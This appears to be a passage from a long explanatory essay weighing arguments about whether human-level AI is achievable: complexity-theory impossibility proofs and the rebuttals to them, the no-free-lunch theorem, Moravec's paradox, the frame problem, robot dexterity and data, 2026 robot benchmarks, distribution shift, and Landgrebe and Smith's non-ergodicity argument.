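Gwern disputes the third premise by pointing out that complexity theory ignores constant factors such as hardware speed, and that an AI could acquire more computers. How much the extra computing power helps depends on the method. A million times more computing power lets a method handle cases a thousand times larger if its running time grows as n², but only about twenty more items if it grows as 2^n. The third premise is therefore nearly true of exhaustive search, where Gwern's reply is weak, but the premise is false for the better methods people use on most real problems.

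Complexity theory doesn't support the fourth and fifth premises, which are about the world. A delivery company that shortens its routes by 1 or 2% has a large advantage, because profit margins in the business are only a few per cent. Small advantages also add up. Using the chess ratings of Magnus Carlsen at his peak and a leading program of 2016, Gwern calculates that the program would win about 94% of games against him, and 99.8% of five-game matches without draws. As for Naam's example, an AI could copy itself, which would give a successor with 100% of its own intelligence.

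The essay also quotes the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that P versus NP is very relevant to AI but not to the differences between humans and machines. If P ≠ NP, the limit plausibly applies to brains as well as to computers. To defeat humanity, robots would need only imperfect rules of thumb that were better than ours, not a fast way to solve every problem in NP.

### The Ingenia theorem

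Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five co-authors make a more ambitious argument, about building the AI in the first place. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024), they accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation, and that a program that behaves like a person may therefore exist. But they set out to prove that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in any realistic amount of time.

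They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. They call her task AI-by-Learning: given a size limit K, find a program A of at most K bits such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here is what the symbols mean:

- s is a situation, drawn at random from D and written as a string of n bits.
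- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour is acceptable.
- ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat chance. It can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed number d.

Her learning method also does not have to work every time. It only has to produce such a program with probability δ(n), which can be as small as ε(n). Suppose there are a thousand possible behaviours, ten of them are acceptable in each situation, n is 100 and d is 2. Random choice would be right 1% of the time, so A must be right at least 1.01% of the time, and only one training attempt in ten thousand has to produce such an A.

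Van Rooij and colleagues made the other conditions generous too. Dr Ingenia's data contain no errors or bias, she may use any method, including ones not yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must be harder still for real engineers, whose data are messy.

The proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k and a promise that one of two cases holds:

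- **Perfect:** an efficient program of at most k bits gets y right for every x.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, gets y right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With n = 10,000 and δ = 1/2, the last term is 1/2^100, which is practically zero. Determining which case holds is NP-hard, even though the two cases are almost as far apart as they could be.

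Suppose now that Dr Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour that goes with it, and set K = k.
2. Run the learning method many times, which gives many candidate programs.
3. Test every candidate on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best candidate is right clearly more than half the time, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

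In the chance case, no program within the size limit can do clearly better than half. In the perfect case, a good program exists, so running the learning method enough times will almost certainly find one that beats chance. She would therefore have a fast method for an NP-hard problem. If no such method exists, even one that uses randomness, then AI-by-Learning has no fast method either.

Van Rooij and colleagues drew sweeping conclusions. They argued that attempts to scale AI up to situations of human complexity will consume astronomical resources, so claims that AGI is inevitable in the near future are false. They called the systems that companies build "decoys" and said nobody can keep their errors small. In their view, building a mind piece by piece will not work either, because joining the pieces would amount to a fast method for building the whole, which they hold to be impossible.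 They also wrote that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough.

### Why the theorem does not apply to human behaviour

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) traced the gap in the argument to its use of D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Dr Ingenia's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can draw examples quickly, and the learning method has to succeed on all of them.

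The proof needs the second meaning, because a method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the artificial data in Perfect-vs-Chance. Step 2 would then produce nothing useful, and no contradiction would follow. With the second meaning the theorem is correct, but it shows only that some functions that are easy to calculate are hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-hard, when that problem might have only two options per rule.

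Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules, the pictures they look at contain edges and surfaces, and the sentences they write are mostly grammatical. Van Rooij and colleagues made part of the engineer's task harder by requiring her method to work on every distribution, including arbitrary ones. Their other conditions made her task easier, and they believed the result was a lower limit on the real difficulty, but this requirement means it may not be.

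Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", the collection on which AlexNet succeeded in 2012. The mathematics stays the same, so the same proof would imply that learning to label ImageNet is intractable. A defender could answer that ImageNet's pictures are limited in size, whereas the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex. That answer does not apply to Guerzhoy's second example. The proof would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is easy for pictures of any size.

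The size limit K is a separate weakness. Van Rooij and colleagues took the hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance from Hirahara's *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022). Hirahara's proof uses data that fit a simple kind of rule, which adds up certain bits of x and reports whether the sum is odd. A computer can easily find such a rule by solving a set of equations. For example, if x has three bits and the examples are 100 → 1, 010 → 0 and 001 → 1, then the first and third bits count and the second does not. The NP-hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would do the same job.

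Writing down such a rule takes about n bits, one for each bit of x, so the hard cases are those in which K is smaller than n. In those cases, Dr Ingenia's entire AI would have to take up less space than the description of a single situation. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as the memory she has available, which she can increase by buying more. A small increase would be enough here, and real language models have billions of weights.

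Hirahara explains that nobody has proved that learning is NP-hard when the learner may use a program of any reasonable size, and that proving it faces deep obstacles. Such learning is provably hard if secure codes exist, because a program that could learn anything could also learn to break a code. Van Rooij and colleagues could repair this part of their argument with this stronger assumption, but the theorem would still concern arbitrary data, so Guerzhoy's objection would remain.

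Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI through learning intractable, not that it is possible. His rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In June 2026, *Current Directions in Psychological Science* published a short review by van Rooij and Guest, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They repeat that training AI up to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI this way. They allow that AI may imitate people on well-defined tasks. They do not cite Guerzhoy or answer his objection.

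### No free lunch and inductive bias

The theorem also leaves out the preferences that a learning system starts with. Suppose a system has to learn a rule that turns two bits into one, and has seen three of the four possible inputs:

| Input | Output under "or" | Output under "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 (not yet seen) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two rules both fit three examples perfectly but disagree about a fourth input. If the rules are equally likely, any prediction about that input will be right half the time. David Wolpert proved a general version of this in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible rules, with each given the same weight, every learning method, from random guessing to the best neural network, does equally well on inputs it has not seen.

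A system can therefore learn from examples only if it favours some rules over others, and this preference is its inductive bias. Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type that favours rules about small patches of a picture. A detector that covers a whole 224-by-224-pixel colour image needs 150,528 weights. Each of AlexNet's first detectors covers 11 by 11 pixels and needs only 363, and the network slides the same detector across the whole picture. This builds in the assumption that an edge in one corner is the same sort of thing as an edge in another. The assumption is true of photographs, so the network needs far fewer examples. It would not help with data where each number's position has its own meaning, as in a tax return.

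The no-free-lunch theorem, which people sometimes cite as evidence that general intelligence is impossible, averages a learner's performance over every possible rule. Nearly all of those rules are patternless lists of outputs that no process in nature would produce. A learner that does well on the rules that do occur must do worse on the patternless ones, but nobody would notice the loss. The theorem does show that no learner is general in the absolute sense that Majumdar criticised. Neither theorem settles the practical question of whether researchers can find biases that suit the things people do. A bias that suits the training data can also mislead the system when its surroundings change.

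Children show that suitable inductive biases exist. The Ingenia theorem covers every learning method, and a child learns to behave like a human being from about twenty years of examples. If human behaviour were intractable to learn by any method, children could not learn it either. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution gave children a head start, but that head start is an inductive bias, and engineers may be able to build one into a machine too.

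Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that evolution is evidence that finding that bias does not take a prohibitive amount of computation, since a physical process on Earth produced human beings. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. He finds P = NP easier to believe, and it would also remove the reason for thinking the task intractable.

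*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* examines the theory that people manage by using a collection of simple rules of thumb suited to their surroundings. It proves that adapting such a collection to its environment is itself intractable, even if the two evolved together. The proof concerns the general problem, so it does not show that our own environment is one of the hard cases. But evolution took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms, so its success does not show that engineers can repeat the work with far fewer resources.

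### What a repaired proof would have to show

A proof that learning human-level intelligence is intractable would need mathematical definitions of human behaviour and of what counts as close enough to it. Without these definitions, nobody can turn a known hard problem into a question about human data. Requiring only that a computer can generate the behaviour quickly is far too weak, because gibberish also meets that requirement.

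The proof would then have to show that people's behaviour contains something that is hard to learn and that matters. Someone with pen and paper can encrypt a message with a secret random key, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But neither could another person, so this failure would not count against a machine. If the data include the person's working as well as the final answer, the task may become easy. Guerzhoy also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If most of the procedures they follow already exist as computer code, a system could learn them from the code.

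The proof would also have to cover learners with large programs and with biases chosen to suit human data. NP-hardness describes only how the required computation grows with problem size, so the proof would need to estimate the computation required for situations as complex as those people meet. A task that requires too much computation only in more complex situations is no obstacle to AGI.

Finally, the proof would have to fit what existing systems do. Van Rooij and colleagues wrote that AI systems fail even the low standard in their theorem. If replies are a hundred characters long, typed with 26 letters and a space, random typing would produce an acceptable one with a probability of about 10^−125, even if a billion billion different replies were acceptable. The standard therefore consists almost entirely of the margin ε(n). For a question of a hundred characters, or 800 bits, and d = 2,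 the margin is one acceptable reply in 640,000. Chatbots easily pass that standard on ordinary questions, though careful tests still find differences between them and people.

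## Seeing, moving and common sense

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Most people find the multiplication much harder. Neither undecidability nor intractability explains the delay, because programs now do both tasks in a fraction of a second. A more promising explanation is that tasks people do without effort are hard to get machines to do, and that researchers did not notice this until they tried.

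### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Researchers call this contrast Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve the parts of animal brains that handle seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, people find arithmetic hard because their brains are badly suited to it, and a fairly simple machine can overtake them.

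Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1986, "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best." This makes those abilities hard to program, because a programmer can only write down steps that somebody can describe. Anyone who can do long division can list the steps, but nobody can say how they recognise their sister's face. The roboticist Rodney Brooks blamed the researchers' own tastes, writing in 2002 that early AI researchers had equated intelligence with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and calculus, and had ignored things a four-year-old can do, such as telling a cup from a chair.

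Researchers badly underestimated how hard vision would be. In 1966 Seymour Papert, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned to have students build a significant part of a visual system over one summer. A computer receives a picture of a cup as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each point in the image. Switching on a lamp or moving the camera slightly changes nearly all the numbers, although the cup is the same. For decades researchers wrote rules for finding edges, shapes and shading, but the rules that worked on tidy scenes failed on cluttered ones. After 2012, neural networks trained on labelled photographs replaced these rules.

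The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan attacked the paradox in January 2026, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, for the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. He pointed out that nobody has ever tested it. A test would take a fair sample of tasks and compare how hard they are for people and for machines, and he thinks researchers have looked at only two of the four possible combinations:

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
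|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | noughts and crosses, judging how bright a picture is | playing football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting hit songs, reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and AI are too dull to discuss, and tasks that are hard for both attract little serious work. Suppose there were a hundred tasks, twenty-five for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. We could not then predict how hard a task is for AI from how hard it is for people. But anyone who ignored the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both would see only tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other.

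Narayanan is right that the paradox cannot predict which ability machines will gain next. People cited vision as a prime example until computers got better at it. The evolutionary explanation also implies the wrong order. Seeing evolved long before language, yet computers recognised objects in photographs well before they could hold an ordinary conversation. Narayanan suggests that AI learns fastest where it gets immediate and accurate feedback, as in chess. Its recent successes in mathematics fit this, because a computer can check a proof.

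Minsky's version survives the objection better because it explains why certain abilities were hard to *program*, and programming was how researchers built nearly everything until the 1990s. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, adds that machines can learn many abilities that nobody can program, but only if there are data to learn from, so the paradox is about scarce data. The internet supplied labelled photographs and an enormous amount of text, but very little about physical tasks such as washing a pan.

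### Common sense and the frame problem

Common sense was the hardest thing to write down. It includes facts so obvious that adults rarely mention them, for instance that an upturned cup spills its tea. McCarthy and many others hoped to state such facts in formal logic and have a program infer what to do. In 1969 he and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this plan that they called the frame problem.

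Suppose a household robot has these facts about a kitchen:

- The mug is on the table.
- The mug contains tea.
- The lamp is on.
- The window is open.

It also has a rule that if the robot moves an object to a place, the object is then at that place. When the robot moves the mug to the sink, it follows only that the mug is in the sink. The robot cannot conclude that the lamp is still on, because no rule excludes the possibility that moving mugs switches off lamps. The programmer can add a rule that moving an object does not affect the lamp, but would need such a rule for every pairing of an action with a fact. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that makes about 100,000 rules, nearly all for cases where the action leaves the fact unchanged.

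The natural remedy is to assume that everything stays the same unless an action changes it. STRIPS, a planning program that researchers in California wrote around 1970, gave each action one list of facts to add and another to delete, and left all other facts unchanged. This works if the lists are complete. But moving the mug also moves the tea, and if the mug was holding down a letter beside the open window, the letter may blow away. The programmer has to anticipate such effects when writing the lists, though a person would see them at once.

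Logicians tried to build the assumption into logic itself, so that a program could draw a conclusion by default and withdraw it later. McCarthy's example is concluding that a bird can fly until one hears that it is a penguin. In 1986 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed that the simplest versions of this idea go wrong. In a kitchen version of their example, the robot fills a kettle, waits a minute and switches it on. The program should conclude that the water gets hot. It picks the story with the fewest unexpected changes, but in a second story the water vanishes during the wait, so nothing heats up. Each story contains one such change, the heating or the vanishing, so the program has no basis for picking the sensible one.

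By the 1990s logicians had good solutions to this narrower problem. Raymond Reiter's, for example, was to list, for each fact, all the actions that can change it, but someone still had to know those actions and write them down.

Expert systems had the same shortage. McCarthy once told MYCIN, a blood-infection program with no facts about time or death, that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines. It recommended two weeks of an antibiotic, which would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died well before then. The doctors whose knowledge went into MYCIN knew this. McCarthy blamed the way engineers forced what the experts told them into a predetermined framework.

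The Cyc database was an attempt to supply the missing knowledge by hand. By 2017 it held about 24.5 million statements and had taken well over a thousand person-years. Turing's 1950 plan would have taken three thousand, so Cyc is the closest anyone has come to trying it. McCarthy called the result "large but spotty" in 2007. People who write down common sense can't list what they have left out, and usually find out only when the program makes a silly mistake.

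Language models acquired much of this knowledge without anyone writing it down. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense built from sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The program has to determine what "it" refers to. Replacing "big" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so grammar is no help. By 2019 language models got about 90% of such questions right. Word associations gave away some of the answers, so the score slightly overstated the models' common sense, but models have improved greatly since, and current ones easily handle the letter under the mug. Text may suit this kind of learning well because writers mention what changes and leave out what stays the same. Almost everything people write therefore relies on the assumption that logicians struggled to state.

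Text also leaves out physical skills. Physical Intelligence observes that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to clean a greasy pan, because people already know how to do it but can't explain it.

### Touch, contact and control

No undecidability theorem applies to folding laundry, since folding a towel is a finite task and anyone can check the result by looking at the corners. Complexity theory is more relevant to movement. In 1979 John Reif proved that planning the motion of a jointed body among obstacles is NP-hard. But his result covers the worst case for arbitrarily complicated bodies and obstacles, and people fold towels without solving that general problem.

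Cloth makes laundry hard for robots. Six numbers give a box's position and orientation, but no short list can do this for a crumpled shirt, which is partly out of sight and changes shape as soon as the robot picks up a corner. In *Humanoid robots can sprint and box*, the robotics lecturer Wai-keung Fung compares this with running, where the track keeps its shape and the finish is in a known place. A humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at a 2026 competition in Beijing, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But Fung writes that no robot can yet reliably do a whole load of laundry, from carrying the basket to ironing.

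People rely on touch for such work more than they realise. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), cites research that found about 17,000 pressure receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. One type detects the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. He also describes two films from the laboratory of the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, after an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

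Most robot hands have nothing comparable. According to Brooks, the most common kind is still a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, and nobody has built a hand with jointed fingers that is strong and durable enough for industry. Robots often learn from a person who steers them by remote control and usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, estimated that robots trained this way have a precision of one to three centimetres, which is enough to handle a towel but far too coarse for a button.

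Feeling a slip is useful only if the hand reacts in time. A robot controls its grip by repeatedly measuring the position of its fingers and the forces on them, comparing these with the target, and adjusting the motors. Figure's *Helix*, a control system for humanoid robots, runs this loop 200 times a second, while a slower model works out what to do. A glass that comes free of the grip falls only about a tenth of a millimetre in one pass of the loop, but it would fall 1.2 metres, more than the height of most tables, if the robot had to wait half a second for the slower model.

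So the fast part and the thoughtful part have to be separate, and even a clever language model does not supply the fast part. Anthropic reported in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves but can do real tasks when they supervise a controller trained beforehand. Engineers used to write such controllers by hand. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a single trained network that replaced 109,504 lines of code for balance and movement.

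### The data gap

Robots may be able to learn skills that nobody can program, but they lack the data. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, measured the shortage in years. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model. Robot data must combine video with motor commands, and the largest collection reported by August 2025 held about one year's worth. Companies had gathered it in under a year, so at the same pace they would need on the order of 100,000 years to match the data used for language models.

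Robots can practise day and night in simulation. This works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but it fails for handling objects. What happens when a finger meets a glass depends on tiny deformations and on friction between microscopically rough surfaces, and nobody can measure these well enough to model them. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can determine whether the robot carries the glass or drops it, so a robot can learn a grip that works perfectly in the simulator but fails in the real world.

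Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video of people, but he doubts that anyone will soon recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. Figure is relying on video anyway, but instead of using YouTube it collects its own from people who film their daily chores. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports uploads of 30 minutes of video every second, or 1,800 years of video per year. At that rate, one company could collect Goldberg's 100,000 years in about 56 years, or much sooner if the uploads keep growing. The comparison is too favorable to Figure, because a film of someone folding a towel doesn't record motor commands or how hard the person pressed.

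Brooks objects to this. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because engineers already knew how to record them and keep what matters. The telephone industry had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. He writes that to think a machine can learn dexterity without one "is probably dumb". He expects the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

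Goldberg expects methods that learn from data to prevail eventually. To collect that data, he proposes starting robots that combine learning with conventional engineering on narrow paid jobs and recording everything they do. His company, Ambi Robotics, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million parcels. A few times an hour, one of its machines drops a parcel and a person helps out.

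### What robots could do in 2026

The best survey of the evidence is *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), which the research group Epoch AI published in February. The results in the table come from it.

| Task and setting | Success rate | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed goods in warehouses (Amazon's Vulcan and similar) | over 99% | close to equal for Vulcan |
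| Folding napkins for 24 hours (DYNA Robotics) | 99.4% | about 60% |
| Sorting parcels on a conveyor for an hour (Figure) | about 95% | about a quarter |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts (Physical Intelligence) | 95% | about a fifth on simple items |
| Folding jeans (Physical Intelligence) | 75% | a tenth or less |

Robots succeed less often and work more slowly as the objects become more varied. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had cleaned a whole kitchen, and for cooking and furniture assembly they found robots doing only parts of the job. They consider speed a smaller obstacle than adapting to new objects and places, since a robot that spends half an hour on the laundry still saves its owner the trouble.

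In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 system in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy 13 to 15 toys into a basket, fold towels, or make a bed, using each household's own furniture. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the robot had up to three minutes per towel, got no credit for a partly finished job, and failed the trial if a human intervened for safety. It succeeded in 56% of the trials. This measure is strict, since a robot that put away each toy correctly 96% of the time would clear all 14 only about 56% of the time.

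Figure also trained a second copy of the system on the same data for the three chores but without the videos of people, and it succeeded 9% of the time. The network design, training method and scoring were identical, so the videos account for the difference. This is the strongest evidence so far that missing data held robots back, and it counts against Brooks's view that video is the wrong kind of data. It does not show that video is enough, and Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports Figure's own caution that nobody has solved general humanoid robotics.

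In September 2025 Holson, a sceptic, published fifteen everyday challenges for robots, such as using a key and turning a sock inside out. Brooks cited them as things any eight-year-old can do. Holson expected them to take years, but Physical Intelligence completed eleven within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. The company needed under nine hours of new data for most tasks. A standard vision-and-language model given the same new data, but no earlier training on robots, completed none.

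The robots succeeded on only 52% of attempts on average, and Rivière and Denain estimate that the one with the key worked at about a fifth of human speed. Their successes mean Brooks was wrong to suggest that such tasks must wait for a proper sense of touch, but his argument may still explain the fumbling, since the woman with numbed fingertips also struggled before lighting her match.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, against 89.4% on RLBench, a test in simulation. The widely repeated 12% figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, on which the best team completed 12.4% of tasks in full, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*. BEHAVIOR-1K is also a simulation, as Stanford HAI's *AI Experts Establish the "North Star" for Domestic Robotics Field* makes clear. The two scores therefore compare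 mostly short manipulations with whole chores, both in simulation.

In a late November test, Artificial Analysis (2026) had nine of the best language models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, while a separate controller kept it upright. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 points out of 100, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models steered perfectly through a warehouse. None got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 combined attempts at loading a dishwasher they racked five dishes, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. In a side experiment, the researchers told the models that a dish was fragile, and seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models surely had the common sense to know what "fragile" means, but they lacked the manual skill to handle the dish safely.

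Better tools can make up some of the difference. In a separate experiment, Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms. It succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. When researchers let the same model set the speed of the arms and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median time of four minutes.

Companies can also simplify a robot's surroundings. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, a Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour, behind extra safety barriers and with improved wireless coverage. An ordinary shop is harder to simplify. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot put six humanoids to work in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours, and Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robots Put On 24-Hour Shift At China Convenience Store* reports that they completed 1,730 tasks.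 That is twelve per robot per hour, and 683 of the tasks were customer greetings. The cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin on its route, did not pick it up, wandered out of the shop, and never found its way back to its place.

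## Situations that training did not cover

BMW could keep a robot's surroundings much the same from one day to the next, but a home, a shop or a street keeps changing. A system that learns from examples works best on cases that resemble those examples. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations in a system's training and the ones it encounters later. Such a shift can cause a system that passed every test to fail.

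Suppose a driving program correctly identifies what is ahead in 99% of dry-weather pictures and 60% of snowy ones. If 1% of the test pictures show snow, its score is

0.99 × 99% + 0.01 × 60% = 98.6%

In a city where 30% of the pictures show snow, the same program scores 87.3%, because the test score was an average over a different mixture of situations.

### The long tail

Snow is easy to foresee, but much of what goes wrong on a road comes from many kinds of events that are each very rare, such as a mattress in the fast lane, a funeral procession or a loose horse. Engineers call these the long tail.

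Turing's idea about items seen exactly once, which Kalai and colleagues applied to birthdays, can also estimate how much of the tail is missing from a record. The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codes, published the method. Suppose a company logs 10,000 road events, and 300 kinds of event appear in the log exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 300/10,000, or 3%, of new events will be of a kind that is not in the log. If we pick an event from the log at random, there is a 3% chance that it is one of those 300, which would mean that its kind does not appear among the other 9,999. The next event on the road has nearly the same chance of being of a kind missing from the full log.

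More driving shrinks this share, but how fast depends on how many kinds of rare event there are. If there are 1,000 kinds, and each happens once in 100 million miles on average, a fleet meets one of them about every 100,000 miles.

| Miles driven | Kinds the fleet has met | Chance that the next strange event is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 95 | 90% |
| 100 million | 632 | 37% |
| 300 million | 950 | 5% |

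If there were instead 100,000 kinds of strange event, each a hundred times rarer, the fleet would meet strange events just as often, but after 300 million miles 97% of them would still be of a new kind. Engineers could therefore learn little about how much work remained from good performance on ordinary roads.

The Good–Turing estimate also assumes that new events come from the same source as the old ones, so it fails when the company moves to a different city. It also measures how often new kinds of event occur rather than how often the system fails. A driver who has never seen a mattress on the road will still steer round it, and the important question is whether a machine can too.

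### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that machines will never manage this as people do. They argued in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that AGI is impossible, and they restated the case in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

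1. People, and the surroundings they live in, are complex systems.
2. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
4. So no computer can reproduce what people do, above all in conversation and in unfamiliar situations.

Landgrebe and Smith mean more by "complex" than "complicated". Simon's (2023) *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* lists their seven marks of a complex system. The system's parts change over time, they affect one another in different ways, and several physical forces act on them at once. A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down, its boundary with its surroundings shifts, and tiny differences can grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, and the 2026 essay builds its formal case on this feature.

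A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs. One person who rolls a die 6,000 times and 6,000 people who each roll once will all get an average of about 3.5. Written out, the condition for a quantity X is

average of X over time along one run → E[X], as the run gets longer

where E[X] is the average over all possible runs. A process is non-ergodic if the average over time never settles, or if it settles on something else.

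Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The two averages are

average over players: ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05 per round

average over time for one player: √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round

If four players start with $100 each and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of wins and losses over two rounds, they end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average has grown 5% a round to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average over all possible outcomes is about $13,150, while a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous winnings produce the high average.

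Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. Training looks for a network with a low average error on its examples, and this average predicts later errors only if the later cases come from the same distribution. They hold that human life never meets that condition because it is non-ergodic. In their view, some later cases will always lie outside what the training examples could represent, so a low training error does not guarantee a low error later.

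Landgrebe and Smith are right that there is no guarantee. But the gamble undermines the rest of their argument, because it is non-ergodic and still easy to model. A program that watched a few hundred rounds could learn the two multipliers and the odds, and then calculate any player's chances. Solomonoff's ideal predictor does not need ergodicity either, only a sequence that some program generates. Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, but then something other than non-ergodicity makes those systems hard to model. Their argument has to rest on the other six features, for which the essay offers no comparable mathematics.

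Landgrebe and Smith's claim also differs from the two usual explanations of slow progress, undecidability and engineering limits. They argue that nobody can get the information needed to compute a complex system's behaviour, not that the behaviour would be uncomputable if its laws and starting state were known. Simulating a brain, for instance, would require the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They are materialists and, unlike Penrose, do not rely on special physics in the brain. They also think that faster computers and larger networks would not help. Mathematicians have proved that a big enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs, but Landgrebe and Smith answer that this does not show that training will find the right network, and they doubt that human behaviour is a fixed function.

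So the claim is about what people can ever know, and the word "never" needs strong support. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, notes that the book promises a mathematical impossibility, with the halting problem as an example, but contains no proof of one. Instead, it argues that known mathematics does not suffice and cites eminent physicists who believe that no suitable new mathematics will come. Rapaport compares this to arguing that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

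### Whether a machine needs a full model

Even if nobody can model a complex system completely, a machine may not need a complete model. Rapaport argues that every model leaves things out and is useful for that reason. A hot-air balloonist who tried to track each atom of gas would never take off. People also manage with partial knowledge of a changing world. A machine would have to perform within the range of human ability, and people sometimes miss the point of a joke or freeze in an emergency.

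Simon makes the same point with hurricanes. People deal with them partly by using computer forecasts, which are approximate. If that counts as coping, approximate models are good enough for coping. If it does not, people cannot cope with hurricanes either, and it is unfair to demand that a machine do so. Simon adds that a model can behave like hurricanes in general without predicting where a particular one will land. Similarly, a machine could have human-level intelligence without being an exact copy of any person.

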